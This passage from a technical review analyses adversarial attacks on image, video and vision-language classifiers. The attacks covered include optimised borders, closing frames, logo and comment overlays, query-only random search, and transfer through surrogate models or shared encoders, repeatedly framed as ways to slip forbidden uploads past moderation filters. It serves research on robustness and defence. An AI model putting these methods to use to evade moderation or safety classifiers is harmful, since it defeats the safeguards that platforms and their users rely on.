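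In the supplement to the 2021 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues placed the added frames at six positions from the start of the clip to the end. The fooling rate on UCF101 stayed at 100% for four of the six classifiers and never fell below 94.2% for the other two. So the attack doesn't require the frames to come last, though viewers are least likely to object to them there.

The design of the card hardly matters either. Fooling rates stayed between 95.2% and 100% with a white background or a different font. But when the pattern was limited to the lettering, which fills 11% to 16% of the card, P3D still failed on 86% to 91% of videos, while ResNet3D failed on only 14% to 19% and I3D-Inception on at most 4%. The pattern therefore has to cover most of the plain background for the attack to work on every classifier.

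Chen and colleagues also considered a simple defender who looks for sudden jumps in the network's internal features between neighbouring video frames. They added a third term to the objective to keep the features of the closing cards close to those of the clip's ordinary video frames. On ResNet3D, a small weight on this term removed most of the difference in features, while larger weights gradually lowered the fooling rate.

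Adding a card leaves the original video complete, as a surrounding border does. In the 2021 version, Chen and colleagues instead describe replacing a few consecutive frames with dummy content. The viewer loses a fraction of a second of video, much as a covering border hides the edges of the picture.

The border has a clear advantage on longer videos. In these tests, the classifier received all 28 video frames, so its input always included the closing cards. If a filter checked many short clips from a ten-minute upload, the cards would appear in the last clip at most, while a border would appear in every clip. An attacker could insert cards throughout the video, but viewers would notice the interruptions.

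### Overlays that cover part of the picture

Other attacks on video cover part of the picture with something viewers are used to seeing. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, used the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. A captioning model writes a harmless description of the first video frame, and a search program chooses where four white copies of it scroll and how transparent they are. The attack is query-only and never changes the wording or colour to suit the classifier. On UCF101 it fooled a C3D classifier on 90.1% of videos, covering 7.5% of the picture area and using an average of 4,273 queries. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, repeated the attack on their own C3D classifier with a limit of 10,000 queries per video.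 It succeeded less often, fooling the classifier on 70.9% of videos when it returned scores and 59.4% when it returned only labels. The comments need no optimised pixels, so some of these errors may occur because the classifiers cope poorly with any text over the action.

*LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) places a logo near a corner of the picture, where many broadcasters put theirs. The attack, which only needs to query the classifier, first chooses a logo, a visual style, a size and a position, then adjusts the logo's pixels. On UCF101 with a C3D classifier, it succeeded on 97% to 98% of untargeted attempts and 49% to 58% of targeted ones, while covering 5% to 6% of the picture. Without the final pixel adjustment, targeted success was only 8% to 9%, although untargeted success was still about 80%. Choosing a good logo and position is thus often enough to cause some error,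 but causing a specific error usually requires optimised pixels. The attack isn't universal, because it computes a new logo for each video, which takes around 26,000 queries when the attack is targeted.

### Video-language models

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of actions. Many newer systems are video-language models, which answer written questions about a video. Nobody seems to have published a test of an adversarial border or perturbed closing frames on a video-language model from 2025 or 2026.

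In the nearest test, *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained one square patch with full access to the model and put it in the lower right corner of every video frame. They aimed to waste computing time by making the model give very long answers to short questions. On driving videos, the average answer from Qwen3-VL-4B grew from 2 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 395. Because the patch was trained to lengthen answers rather than cause wrong labels, this figure can't predict how often a border would succeed.

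In a separate series of tests on the same model, a patch that replaced the pixels in the corner produced answers averaging 173 tokens, while a faint pattern had no effect. Tang and colleagues argue that these models combine and compress information from many video frames, which dilutes faint changes but not a concentrated block of strong ones. Like the patch, a border uses the full range of colours and stays in the same place, so it might also survive this compression, but its pixels are spread thinly around the edge rather than concentrated in one block.

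The corner patch also worked less well on a different kind of video. On another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a patch trained on one collection of driving videos produced answers of about 487 tokens on another driving collection, but only 63 on general videos. A border trained on one kind of upload might have the same weakness. The UCF101 experiment couldn't show this because its training and test videos came from the same collection.

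Video-language models usually process only a sample of the frames in a long video, so they may miss an added closing frame. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that sample at regular intervals typically include the first and last video frames. A closing frame could still reach those models, but models that choose video frames by their relevance to the question would be unlikely to select it. Zhu and colleagues also found that models often miss harmful material visible in every sampled video frame, even when no pixels have been optimised to mislead them. Someone trying to get a forbidden video past such a model may therefore not need an adversarial border.

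## Borders found by querying the model alone

The 2018 borders came from gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. In work first released in 2020 and published in 2022, Croce and colleagues found borders using only the scores the model returned. Their method, Sparse-RS, also makes patches and scattered pixel changes. Its version for borders, Frame-RS, makes covering borders, usually a new one for each photograph.

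### Random search

RS stands for random search. The program starts with a random border, queries the model and records the loss. It then changes a few border pixels at random and queries the model again. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise goes back to the previous border. Each attempt uses one query, and the program stops when the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival:

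```
L(x') = z_y(x') - (largest z_r(x') among the classes r other than y)
```

Here z_r is the model's raw score for class r, and y is the correct label. A loss of 1.5 means the correct class leads by 1.5. A negative loss means another class scores higher, so the model gives a wrong label. If a service returns probabilities instead of raw scores, the attacker can take their logarithms, because log f_y − log f_r equals z_y − z_r. For a targeted attack, the program lowers −log f_t instead, as in the white-box version.

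Frame-RS sets each red, green or blue value to one of its extremes, 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours per pixel. Croce and colleagues expect the largest possible changes to produce a wrong label soonest. A border two pixels wide on a 224 × 224 picture has 1,776 pixels, and therefore 5,328 colour values. With two settings for each value, the number of possible borders has 1,604 digits.

The search doesn't have to find the best border. In a linear model, each value helps or hurts regardless of the others, and a random start sets about half of the 5,328 values the wrong way. If the search flips one random value per query and keeps the flips that help, it corrects half of these mistakes in about 3,700 queries. Real networks aren't linear, and Frame-RS often changes several pixels at once, but this helps explain why a few thousand queries can be enough.

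A random search has to keep only the changes that improve the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calculates the effect of this rule for a simplified attack that changes 20 pixels of a 1,024-pixel picture and needs 10 of them to come from a set of 50 helpful ones. A search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, while one that accepts every random change would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

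The same paper describes the scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS as part of the current standard test for attacks on a few pixels. It also gives an example of how much weaker an attack can be when it proposes changes blindly. On one ImageNet model, an XCiT, 40.3% of the pictures withstood Sparse-RS when it could change 50 pixels, compared with 30.5% for an attack that used gradients.

### Squares that stick out of the border

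How well random search works depends heavily on which changes the program proposes. For patches, Croce and colleagues recolour random squares inside the patch, an idea they took from the earlier Square Attack. The squares start large to bring the loss down quickly, then shrink for fine adjustments. In a 20 × 20 patch, the first squares are 12 pixels on a side.

Changing pixels in square blocks works badly in a strip two pixels wide, because the squares can't be larger than 2 × 2. When Croce and colleagues adapted Square Attack to borders, its proposed squares shrank to single pixels after a quarter of the queries.

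Frame-RS lets the squares extend beyond the border. It picks a random border pixel as one corner of a square, chooses the direction in which the square extends, and recolours only the part on the border. Along a side of the picture, a 3 × 3 square recolours three or six pixels of a two-pixel-wide border. At a corner of the picture, it can recolour eight.

Take an 8 × 8 picture of a cat with a border two pixels wide. The program picks the fourth pixel of the second row and a 3 × 3 square that extends down and to the right:

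```
B B B B B B B B
B B B N N N B B
B B . s s s B B
B B . s s s B B
B B . . . . B B
B B . . . . B B
B B B B B B B B
B B B B B B B B
```

B and N mark border pixels, s marks the part of the square that falls on the picture, and dots mark the rest of the picture. The program recolours only the pixels marked N.

Suppose that, with the current border, the model gives "cat" a raw score of 8.0 and "lynx", the next-highest class, 6.5. The loss is 1.5. The program draws magenta (red and blue at 1, green at 0), colours the three N pixels and queries the model. If the scores are now 7.8 and 6.6, the loss has fallen to 1.2 and the program keeps the magenta. If the next proposal raises the loss to 1.3, the program undoes it. The label is "cat" throughout, so only the scores show which change helped the attack. The attack ends when any other class scores higher than "cat", for example when "fox" reaches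 7.1 while "cat" is at 7.0, which makes the loss −0.1.

Frame-RS first changes squares, then single pixels, and finally one colour channel of one pixel at a time, for example turning a magenta pixel blue. The paper is unclear about when the last phase begins, but in the code that Croce and colleagues released, squares take up the first half of the query budget, single pixels the next quarter and single channels the last quarter. For a frame two pixels wide, the squares are always 3 × 3. For a frame three pixels wide and a budget of 50,000 queries, they start at 9 × 9, shrink to 6 × 6 after about 2,800 queries and to 3 × 3 after about 13,900.

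### A new border for each photograph

Croce and colleagues tested Frame-RS on ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. Untargeted attacks used borders two pixels wide and up to 10,000 queries per photograph. Targeted attacks used borders three pixels wide and up to 50,000 queries, with a random target class for each photograph. The researchers compared Frame-RS with three other query-only attacks: one that estimates gradients, the adapted Square Attack, and SignHunter, an existing search method that works on regions of any shape.

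| Goal and attack | VGG success | VGG queries, mean / median | ResNet success | ResNet queries, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, W = 2: estimated gradients | 57.6% | 5,599 / 6,747 | 70.6% | 4,568 / 3,003 |
| Untargeted, W = 2: Square Attack | 77.8% | 3,391 / 1,292 | 80.7% | 3,073 / 1,039 |
| Untargeted, W = 2: SignHunter | 79.9% | 3,169 / 882 | 88.7% | 2,810 / 964 |
| Untargeted, W = 2: Frame-RS | 90.2% | 2,366 / 763 | 94.0% | 1,992 / 588 |
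| Targeted, W = 3: estimated gradients | 16.1% | 45,536 / 50,000 | 40.6% | 39,753 / 50,000 |
| Targeted, W = 3: Square Attack | 32.9% | 38,463 / 50,000 | 47.5% | 33,321 / 48,439 |
| Targeted, W = 3: SignHunter | 52.0% | 32,223 / 41,699 | 73.2% | 25,929 / 20,998 |
| Targeted, W = 3: Frame-RS | 65.7% | 28,182 / 27,590 | 88.0% | 19,828 / 15,325 |

A gradient attack with full access to the weights succeeded on every photograph in both settings. A working border therefore existed each time, including when Frame-RS failed to find one within the budget. Frame-RS's success rates depended little on the random seed, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point over five runs.

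The query counts include failed attacks, each counted as using the whole query budget, which is why the untargeted means are three times as high as the medians. Among successful attacks, untargeted Frame-RS took about 1,500 queries on average with either network, while targeted Frame-RS took about 16,800 with the VGG and 15,700 with the ResNet. The VGG thus looks harder to attack mainly because attacks on it fail for more photographs.

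Estimating gradients does worse because each estimate takes several queries and is still inaccurate. The program queries the model once with a little random noise added to the border and once with the same noise subtracted from it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction. Croce and colleagues used five random directions per step, or ten queries, so 10,000 queries allowed 1,000 steps. The white-box attack also took 1,000 steps, but it had the exact slope for all 5,328 values at each step. Five random directions give little information about the slope across that many values, even though the program carries each estimate over to the next step.

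Frame-RS also beat the adapted Square Attack, by 12 to 13 percentage points in untargeted tests and 33 to 41 in targeted ones. The overhanging squares are probably the main reason. The two attacks also differ in their starting patterns and in the final single-channel phase, but when Croce and colleagues tested those two changes separately for patches, together they added only one or two points.

The border uses pixels inefficiently compared with other shapes. With the same limit of 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS caused errors on 97.6% of photographs with the VGG and 94.6% with the ResNet by changing 50 pixels anywhere in the picture. The median attack took 88 queries on the VGG and 150 on the ResNet. The border needs 35 times as many pixels, and more queries, for roughly the same success. A movable patch of 20 × 20 pixels succeeded less often than the border, on 87.8% and 79.5% of photographs,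 but it has less than a quarter as many pixels.

### One border for many photographs

A universal border takes far more queries to find. The program tests each proposed border on 30 training photographs and keeps the change if their total loss falls, so each proposal takes 30 queries. After every 10,000 proposals, it switches to 30 new photographs so that the border doesn't fit one batch too closely. A full run of 100,000 proposals uses 300 photographs and 3 million queries, which takes about three and a half days at ten queries per second.

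Croce and colleagues also made targeted borders using only queries, with the same width, target classes and test photographs as their white-box borders. The average success rate was 55.5% with the VGG and 65.3% with the ResNet, compared with more than 99% for the white-box borders. Querying was still the better option for an attacker without the weights, because borders computed on one of these networks never made the other predict the target class.

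On the ResNet, much of the shortfall comes from two difficult classes, "colobus" and "polecat", the latter at 11.2%. The other eight classes averaged about 80%. "Colobus" was also the hardest target on the VGG, at 2.5%, and "digital clock" was again the easiest, at 96.5%. How hard a class is depends partly on the search method, since SignHunter reached 16.8% for "colobus" on the ResNet, four times the rate of Frame-RS.

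Frame-RS had no real advantage on the ResNet in this test. SignHunter averaged 65.5% and the adapted Square Attack 63.6%. A strip six pixels wide has room for ordinary squares, which may be why letting them extend beyond the strip matters less. On the VGG, Frame-RS was still 12.5 points ahead of Square Attack.

The universal border took 3 million queries. That would be enough to find separate borders for targeted attacks on about 106 photographs with the VGG or 151 with the ResNet, and those borders are half as wide and succeed more often. The universal border makes sense for an attacker who has many more pictures than that, or who can query the model now but not later.

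### Query limits and label-only answers

A limit of 1,000 queries per picture would stop nearly all targeted attacks, but would probably still let about half of the untargeted ones succeed, given their median query counts of 763 and 588. It would also prevent an attacker from building a universal border, unless they could spread the queries over many accounts. A service can also make its scores less informative. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes scaling them at random, which makes it harder to tell whether a change has lowered the loss.

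Random search can't use small changes in the model's scores to guide it if the model returns only a label. In the cat example, the model would have answered "cat" to both proposals, and the program couldn't have known which one to keep. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*. With labels alone, Patch-RS caused a ResNet-152 to misclassify 55.4% of photographs, using patches that covered about 10% of the picture. It hit a chosen target on 0.1%, with patches that covered 24%. With scores, Croce and colleagues had reached 79.5% and 55.6% on a ResNet-50, with patches that covered only 0.8% and 3.2%.

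Label-only attacks usually start with a picture that the model already labels wrongly and restore as much of the original as they can without losing the wrong label. Each answer from the model shows whether the attack has restored too much. Chen, Li and colleagues paste in a large rectangle from a photograph of the target class and shrink it. This succeeded on every photograph after about 1,300 queries, but the final rectangle still covered an average of 24% of the picture in targeted attacks on the ResNet.

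*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores scattered pixels instead, and trains a small program during the attack to decide how many to restore at a time. With 0.5% of the picture still changed, the attack succeeded in 75.5% of attempts against a ResNet-50 and 73.0% against a vision transformer. The comparison method succeeded in 29.0% and 15.5%.

This approach doesn't carry over easily to borders. It needs a starting point that the model already gets wrong, and if only a two-pixel border may differ from the original, any such starting point is already a successful attack. An attacker could begin with a very wide border and narrow it step by step, but would still need to optimise its colours along the way, because a strip cut from an ordinary photograph is unlikely to influence the model more than the whole picture inside it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

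A vision-language model's answer tells an attacker more than a label alone, even without scores, because its text can be more or less close to what the attacker wants. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this closeness with a separate text model. The attack divides the picture into 49 squares and blanks out each one in turn to see which matters most to the answer. It then adds faint noise to that square, tries 200 random variations of the noise, and moves the noise in the average direction of those that brought the answer closer to the target. If this isn't enough, it goes on to the next square, up to four in total.

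When the target answer was "Unknown", the average similarity between LLaVA-1.5's answers and the target rose from 0.448 to 0.826 in the ImageNet classification test. The paper counts 0.8 as success, and GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 fell just short, averaging 0.759 and 0.772. The attack alters squares inside the picture and limits the noise to 16 brightness levels out of 255. These results therefore don't apply directly to a border, which has stronger colours but a worse position.

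Ai and colleagues report that the attack typically takes 100 to 300 queries per picture. This is hard to believe, because blanking out the squares takes 49 queries and a single round of variations takes 200. Their settings allow 100 rounds per square, or about 80,000 queries for four squares. They acknowledge that strict query limits and expensive commercial services are still an obstacle.

All the models they name date from 2023 and 2024. No one appears to have published a test of a border found by queries, with or without scores, on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

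## Whether a border made on one model fools another

An attacker who can't query a model has to compute the border on a surrogate model. In 2018, Żołna and colleagues assumed that such a border would transfer, citing a 2016 paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow that predates adversarial borders. Later experiments contradict this assumption for borders meant to make a model predict a chosen class. For borders meant to cause any misclassification, the results vary widely from one target model to another.

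### Borders moved between VGG and ResNet

Croce and colleagues tested transfer with the universal targeted borders, six pixels wide, that they had computed with full access to VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They put each border on new photographs and showed these to both networks. The success rates are averages over ten target classes:

| Border computed on | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|
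| VGG | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet | 0.0% | 99.8% |

Each figure covers 50,000 attempts (5,000 photographs with ten targets each), so a rate that rounds to 0.0% means fewer than 25 successes. A classifier that picked labels at random would choose the target about 50 times. The results therefore show no sign that the borders make the other network more likely to choose the target.

Croce and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the attack that adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and follows the total. This had improved transfer for faint attacks on single pictures. It did not improve transfer for borders, which had success rates of 99.3% and 99.7% on the source networks and again 0.0% on the other network.

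Square patches transferred little better than borders. Patches of 50 × 50 pixels computed on the ResNet succeeded against the VGG on 3.3% of photographs, and those computed on the VGG succeeded against the ResNet on 0.0%. The failure to transfer is therefore not specific to borders. But the experiment tested only one pair of networks, with one surrogate at a time, so it doesn't rule out transfer between more similar models.

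### New pictures and new models

A border that works on 99.4% of unseen photographs and on none with another network may look contradictory. A simplified linear model shows why it isn't. Suppose the border has n colour values, and b_i is +1 if value i is at the top of the scale and −1 if it is at the bottom. The border then shifts the target's score on each model by

```
source model:  w_1*b_1 + w_2*b_2 + ... + w_n*b_n
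other model:   v_1*b_1 + v_2*b_2 + ... + v_n*b_n
```

where w and v are the two models' weights for the border values. Neither sum contains the picture inside the border, so the shift is the same for every photograph. That is transfer to new pictures.

The attacker gives each b_i the sign of w_i, which makes every term in the first sum positive. In the second sum, a term is positive only if v_i has the same sign as w_i. If the weights all have the same size and the signs agree half the time by chance, the terms nearly cancel, leaving an effect that is typically about 1/√n of the effect on the source. A six-pixel border has 15,696 colour values, so the fraction would be about 1/125. If the signs agreed 55% of the time, it would be a tenth.

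These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why computing the border from more photographs may not help. The extra photographs add no information about v.

### Why a targeted failure leaves the untargeted question open

Croce and colleagues' 0.0% is the rate at which transferred borders made the second network output the attacker's chosen label. If a border computed on the VGG to produce "digital clock" made the ResNet label a cat as a maypole, it would count as a failure by this measure but as a success in an untargeted attack. The transferred borders may therefore have caused many errors on the second network or hardly any.

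An untargeted test would also need a control. The random-noise borders of 2018 made ResNet-50 mislabel about 8% to 12% of the photographs it had labelled correctly. If a border made on a surrogate fooled the network on 10% of such photographs, it would be no better than noise.

The distinction matters less for the upload filter that Żołna and colleagues had in mind. If a filter has just two labels, "allowed" and "forbidden", any error on a forbidden video marks it as allowed, which is what the attacker wants. The ImageNet result may therefore understate the attacker's chances against such a filter, since it counts only errors that produce one particular class out of 1,000.

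### Closing cards on an unseen video classifier

Chen and colleagues ran an untargeted transfer test with their "thanks for watching" cards. They used five of their six video classifiers as surrogates and left out the sixth. For each video, the program looked for a pattern on the closing cards that minimised

```
λ * max|e| + β_1 * log f1_y(x') + ... + β_5 * log f5_y(x')
```

Here f1 to f5 are the five surrogates, e is the change to the cards, and each β is the weight given to one surrogate. Chen and colleagues then tested the pattern on all six classifiers and repeated the procedure until each classifier had been left out once.

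In each row of their results table, five of the six fooling rates are for surrogates, and only the rate for the omitted classifier measures transfer. When P3D is omitted, for instance, the surrogates' rates range from 50.0% to 86.8%, and the transfer rate, measured on P3D, is 59.0%. The table below lists the transfer results for both video collections. Its second column averages each classifier's rates from the five runs in which it was a surrogate.

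| Classifier | UCF101, as a surrogate | UCF101, omitted | UCF101, omitted, pattern on the clip itself | HMDB-51, omitted | HMDB-51, omitted, pattern on the clip itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 73.3% | 77.6% | 35.7% | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| P3D | 99.0% | 59.0% | 15.4% | 93.5% | 15.2% |
| I3D-ResNet | 88.9% | 39.5% | 0% | 19.1% | 2.1% |
| C3D | 85.4% | 20.8% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| ResNet3D | 75.3% | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
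| I3D-Inception | 52.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract describes the method as having a "strong ability" to transfer across networks. This is fair when the method is compared with perturbing the clip itself, since the closing cards did better in every case except I3D-Inception on HMDB-51, where both attacks failed completely. But an attacker could expect strong transfer only to P3D, CNN+LSTM and perhaps I3D-ResNet. The attack almost always failed against ResNet3D and I3D-Inception.

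The samples also seem to have been small. Every rate for ResNet3D on UCF101 matches a whole number of videos out of 47, so 6.4% is probably three videos. The rates for P3D fit a sample of 39, in which case the margin of error on its 59.0% would be about 15 percentage points. The large differences between classifiers are still not chance, but the difference between 6.4% and 2.0% could easily be.

#### Which classifiers were easy to fool

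The same three classifiers have the highest transfer rates in both datasets, and they also needed the faintest patterns when the attacker had full access. On UCF101, the average change was 0.02 for CNN+LSTM and P3D and 0.05 for I3D-ResNet, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for the others. Transfer in this test may therefore depend mostly on how sensitive the target is to any disturbance in the closing frames.

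The clearest example is CNN+LSTM, which failed slightly more often on UCF101 when the border was computed on other models than when it was computed on CNN+LSTM itself. Some of these errors may come from having a border at all, whatever its pattern. Testing a plain border could settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report one for the transfer test.

Low accuracy doesn't explain why the cards fooled classifiers on HMDB-51, where all six were more than 91% accurate and the cards still fooled P3D on 93.5% of videos. On UCF101, however, the two classifiers that resisted best were also the two most accurate.

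A related surrogate didn't guarantee success either. ResNet3D and I3D-ResNet both extend a ResNet image network to video, yet a pattern computed on I3D-ResNet and four other models fooled ResNet3D on only 6.4% of videos. The attack may have been too short to show how well an ensemble can work, since it stopped after five steps per surrogate, or 25 in all. Nearly half of the attacks on I3D-Inception failed even when it was a surrogate.

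This test was also easier for the attacker than a universal attack, because the program computed a new pattern for every video. Chen and colleagues never tested a single pattern on new videos and a new classifier at the same time.

### A border moved between two video networks

The closest thing to an untargeted transfer test for borders is in a paper on defences, *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020). Lo and Patel computed borders on a 3D Wide ResNet-50 and used them against a 3D ResNeXt-101, with both models trained on UCF101. They computed a new border for each video in five steps, and each border was ten pixels wide on frames of 112 × 112 pixels. When the attacker had full access to the Wide ResNet, such borders reduced its accuracy from 88.4% to 1.0%.

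The targets were five versions of the ResNeXt, each adversarially trained in a different way. One of them, MultiBN, is Lo and Patel's own defence. None had seen borders in training. The table gives the accuracy of each version:

| Version of ResNeXt-101 | No attack | Border computed on this version | Border computed on Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 1.6% | Not reported |
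| TRADES | 82.3% | 3.3% | 65.0% |
| AVG | 68.9% | 18.5% | 62.0% |
| MAX | 72.8% | 5.8% | 63.5% |
| MSD | 70.2% | 1.6% | 52.2% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.3% | 72.4% |

A border computed on the surrogate lowers the target's accuracy by 2 to 18 percentage points, while one computed on the target itself lowers it by 30 to 79. On TRADES, for example, the transferred border causes a loss of 17 points instead of 79. Most of the effect is lost in the transfer, even though both networks are ResNet variants, started from weights published by the same earlier project, and learned the same actions.

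Lo and Patel report how the undefended ResNeXt performs against a border computed on it, but not against one computed on the surrogate, which would be the most relevant figure here. The nearest substitutes are the models trained with TRADES and MSD, which have almost no protection against a border computed on them directly. They lose 17 and 18 points to the transferred border. An undefended target might well lose more, because adversarial training changes which patterns a network responds to, and an undefended surrogate is probably a better match for an undefended target.

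However, some of the 17- or 18-point drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with transfer. The borders appear to be drawn over the picture, and at this width they would hide about a third of it. The test doesn't include a black or random border of the same width, which would show how much accuracy the network loses from the missing pixels alone. Faint noise, which hides nothing, lowered the accuracy of the five versions by at most 1.3 points when computed on the same surrogate.

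### Several surrogates

In the linear model, an attacker with several surrogates would set each border value according to the sum of the surrogates' weights. That sum depends most on the weights the surrogates agree on, and a new model is more likely to share those than weights peculiar to one surrogate. Chen and colleagues don't report transfer from a single surrogate, so we can't tell from their results how much the other four helped.

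*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) shows that an attack computed on an ensemble of vision-language models can cause errors without producing the answer the attacker chose. The attack used faint noise over the whole picture instead of a border, changing brightness by at most 16 levels out of 255. Liu and Lao first computed one universal picture on two, three or four open models, to make the models produce a chosen phrase whatever the user asked. A separate, previously trained program then converted this picture into noise that they could add to ordinary photographs.

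A program that compared the wording of answers with and without the noise found that the noise disturbed 66.4% of 6,615 answers. A language model acting as judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6% of cases. But only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained it word for word or nearly so. Most of these successes were on screenshots and pictures of documents, where a model might copy out text anyway.

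Nearly all the unchanged answers came from one of the four models, BLIP-2. The noise changed none of its 2,205 answers, even when BLIP-2 was in the ensemble used to make the noise. Liu and Lao suggest several possible reasons, including that BLIP-2 shrinks the picture from 448 to 224 pixels per side and then compresses it further. Including a model among the surrogates therefore does not guarantee that the attack will affect it.

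These figures probably don't measure transfer to unseen models. The number of answers is consistent with Liu and Lao testing each ensemble's pictures only on the models in that ensemble. However, the conversion into noise used CLIP's image encoder and no feedback from the ensemble, so the final attack wasn't fully white-box either.

### Shared image encoders

A border should transfer most easily when the surrogate and the target share a component. A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model, which writes an answer from the embedding and the user's question. Developers often reuse an existing encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses CLIP's. If two systems share an encoder and its weights and prepare the picture in the same way, a border changes the embedding identically in both.

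Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using only their encoders, without the language model's weights. Again, the attacks made faint changes to the whole picture instead of adding a border, and the changes were computed separately for each photograph. Untargeted attacks moved the photograph's embedding as far as possible from the original, while targeted attacks moved it towards the embedding of a second photograph.

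At the lowest strength, up to 5% of the brightness scale, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the model's description for 93.0% to 99.8% of photographs. Targeted success varied far more between models, from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision across the strengths tested. Disturbing an embedding is evidently much easier than making it resemble another image's embedding, which also fits the gap Liu and Lao found.

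Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could use such pictures against any system with the same architecture or encoder. They note that the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen share an encoder, which makes up 0.9% of the larger model. An attacker could thus compute a picture on the small version and use it against the large one. The argument is sound for a shared encoder, but a shared architecture is not enough, because two encoders with the same design can have different weights. The success rates Zini and colleagues report come from attacking each model through its own encoder, so they don't show how often a picture computed on the small Qwen would change the large one's answers.

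The same method could produce a border if the program changed only the pixels in the strip. To make the border universal, the program would average the distance between embeddings over many photographs. A thin strip might move the embedding less than noise over the whole picture does, although the 2024 experiment on LLaVA-1.5 shows that a six-pixel border can be enough to control an answer. The attacker would also need to know how the target system resizes and crops pictures before encoding them, because resizing can change the border's width and cropping can remove it, and either would change the embedding.

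## What an upload pipeline does to a border

In the main 2018 experiments, the border went straight from the optimiser to the classifier. Before classifying an uploaded file, a site's software decodes it, picks out some of the video frames, resizes and perhaps crops them, and often compresses them again. Resizing and compression can blur a border a few pixels wide, and cropping can remove it.

### From the uploaded file to the classifier

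*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that social networks typically apply to a picture. The software first converts the format and brings the pixel values into the range 0 to 255. It then shrinks the picture if it exceeds a size limit, applies enhancement filters, and saves the result as a JPEG. The first step should not change a border, because its pixel values are already valid. The filters could change its colours, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

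*TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) measured the resizing and compression by sending 60,000 pictures through each of three platforms. The last column below applies the platforms' size limits to a square picture 1,024 pixels a side, including a border four pixels wide.

| Platform | Size limit | JPEG quality (out of 100) | Width of the border afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 720 pixels wide | 61 to 92, depending on the picture | 2.8 pixels |
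| X | 1,200 pixels wide | 87 | 4 pixels |
| Telegram | 800 pixels high | 85 | 3.1 pixels |

X left pictures of up to 768 × 768 pixels unchanged. These figures describe the file that other users can download. A moderation classifier might receive that file, the original upload or a smaller copy, and platforms rarely publish which. Whichever it receives, the classifier usually has a much smaller input size, so the picture is reduced again.

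For video, the software also has to choose which video frames to look at. The baseline program for finding copied videos in *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) takes one video frame per second. This doesn't affect a constant border, which appears in every video frame. Four of Chen and colleagues' closing cards together last only 0.16 seconds at 25 video frames per second, so the program would miss them about five times in six.

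Of the steps in an upload pipeline, cropping does the most damage to an adversarial border. A common way to prepare a picture for an ImageNet classifier is to shrink its shorter side to 256 pixels and keep the middle 224 × 224. On a square picture, this removes 16 pixels from every edge, four times the width of the widest border in the 2018 experiment. Żołna and colleagues added their borders after reducing the pictures to 224 × 224, so the borders were not cropped. Sites and classifiers crop for convenience, but cropping can also be a deliberate defence.

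### The resizing test of 2018

Żołna and colleagues tested resizing by attacking the same ResNet-50 and varying whether they resized the photograph before or after adding the border. Without a border, this network labels 76.13% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly.

| Order of steps | Input size | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the border, no resizing | 224 + 2W | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
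| Shrink the picture, then add the border | 224 | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Put the border over the picture's outer pixels | 224 | 43.78% | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Add the border, then shrink both together | 224 | 56.12% | 20% | 5.32% | 1.19% |

The last row most closely matches an upload, in which someone adds the border and the site's software then shrinks the border and picture together. Shrinking the image from 226 to 224 pixels, a reduction of less than 1%, removes most of the effect of a one-pixel border. With a four-pixel border, the classifier is still right on only about 595 of the 50,000 photographs after shrinking.

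Żołna and colleagues explain the loss by saying that resizing mixes the border with neighbouring pixels. They don't name their resizing method, but bilinear interpolation, a common choice, shows how this works. Along one row of the picture, the program computes each new pixel from two old neighbours:

```
new pixel j = (1 - s) * old pixel k + s * old pixel k+1
k + s = (226/224) * (j + 0.5) - 0.5
```

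Here k is a whole number and s is the fraction left over. At the left end of the top border, s is almost 0, so the new pixel is a nearly exact copy of the old one. A quarter of the way along, s reaches 0.5 and each new pixel is an even mix of two neighbouring old pixels. If one was magenta and the other green, the result is mid-grey. In the middle of the row, s is back to 0 and the colours are sharp again, but they are one place to the left of where the optimiser put them. The colours then blur and sharpen once more before the right end.

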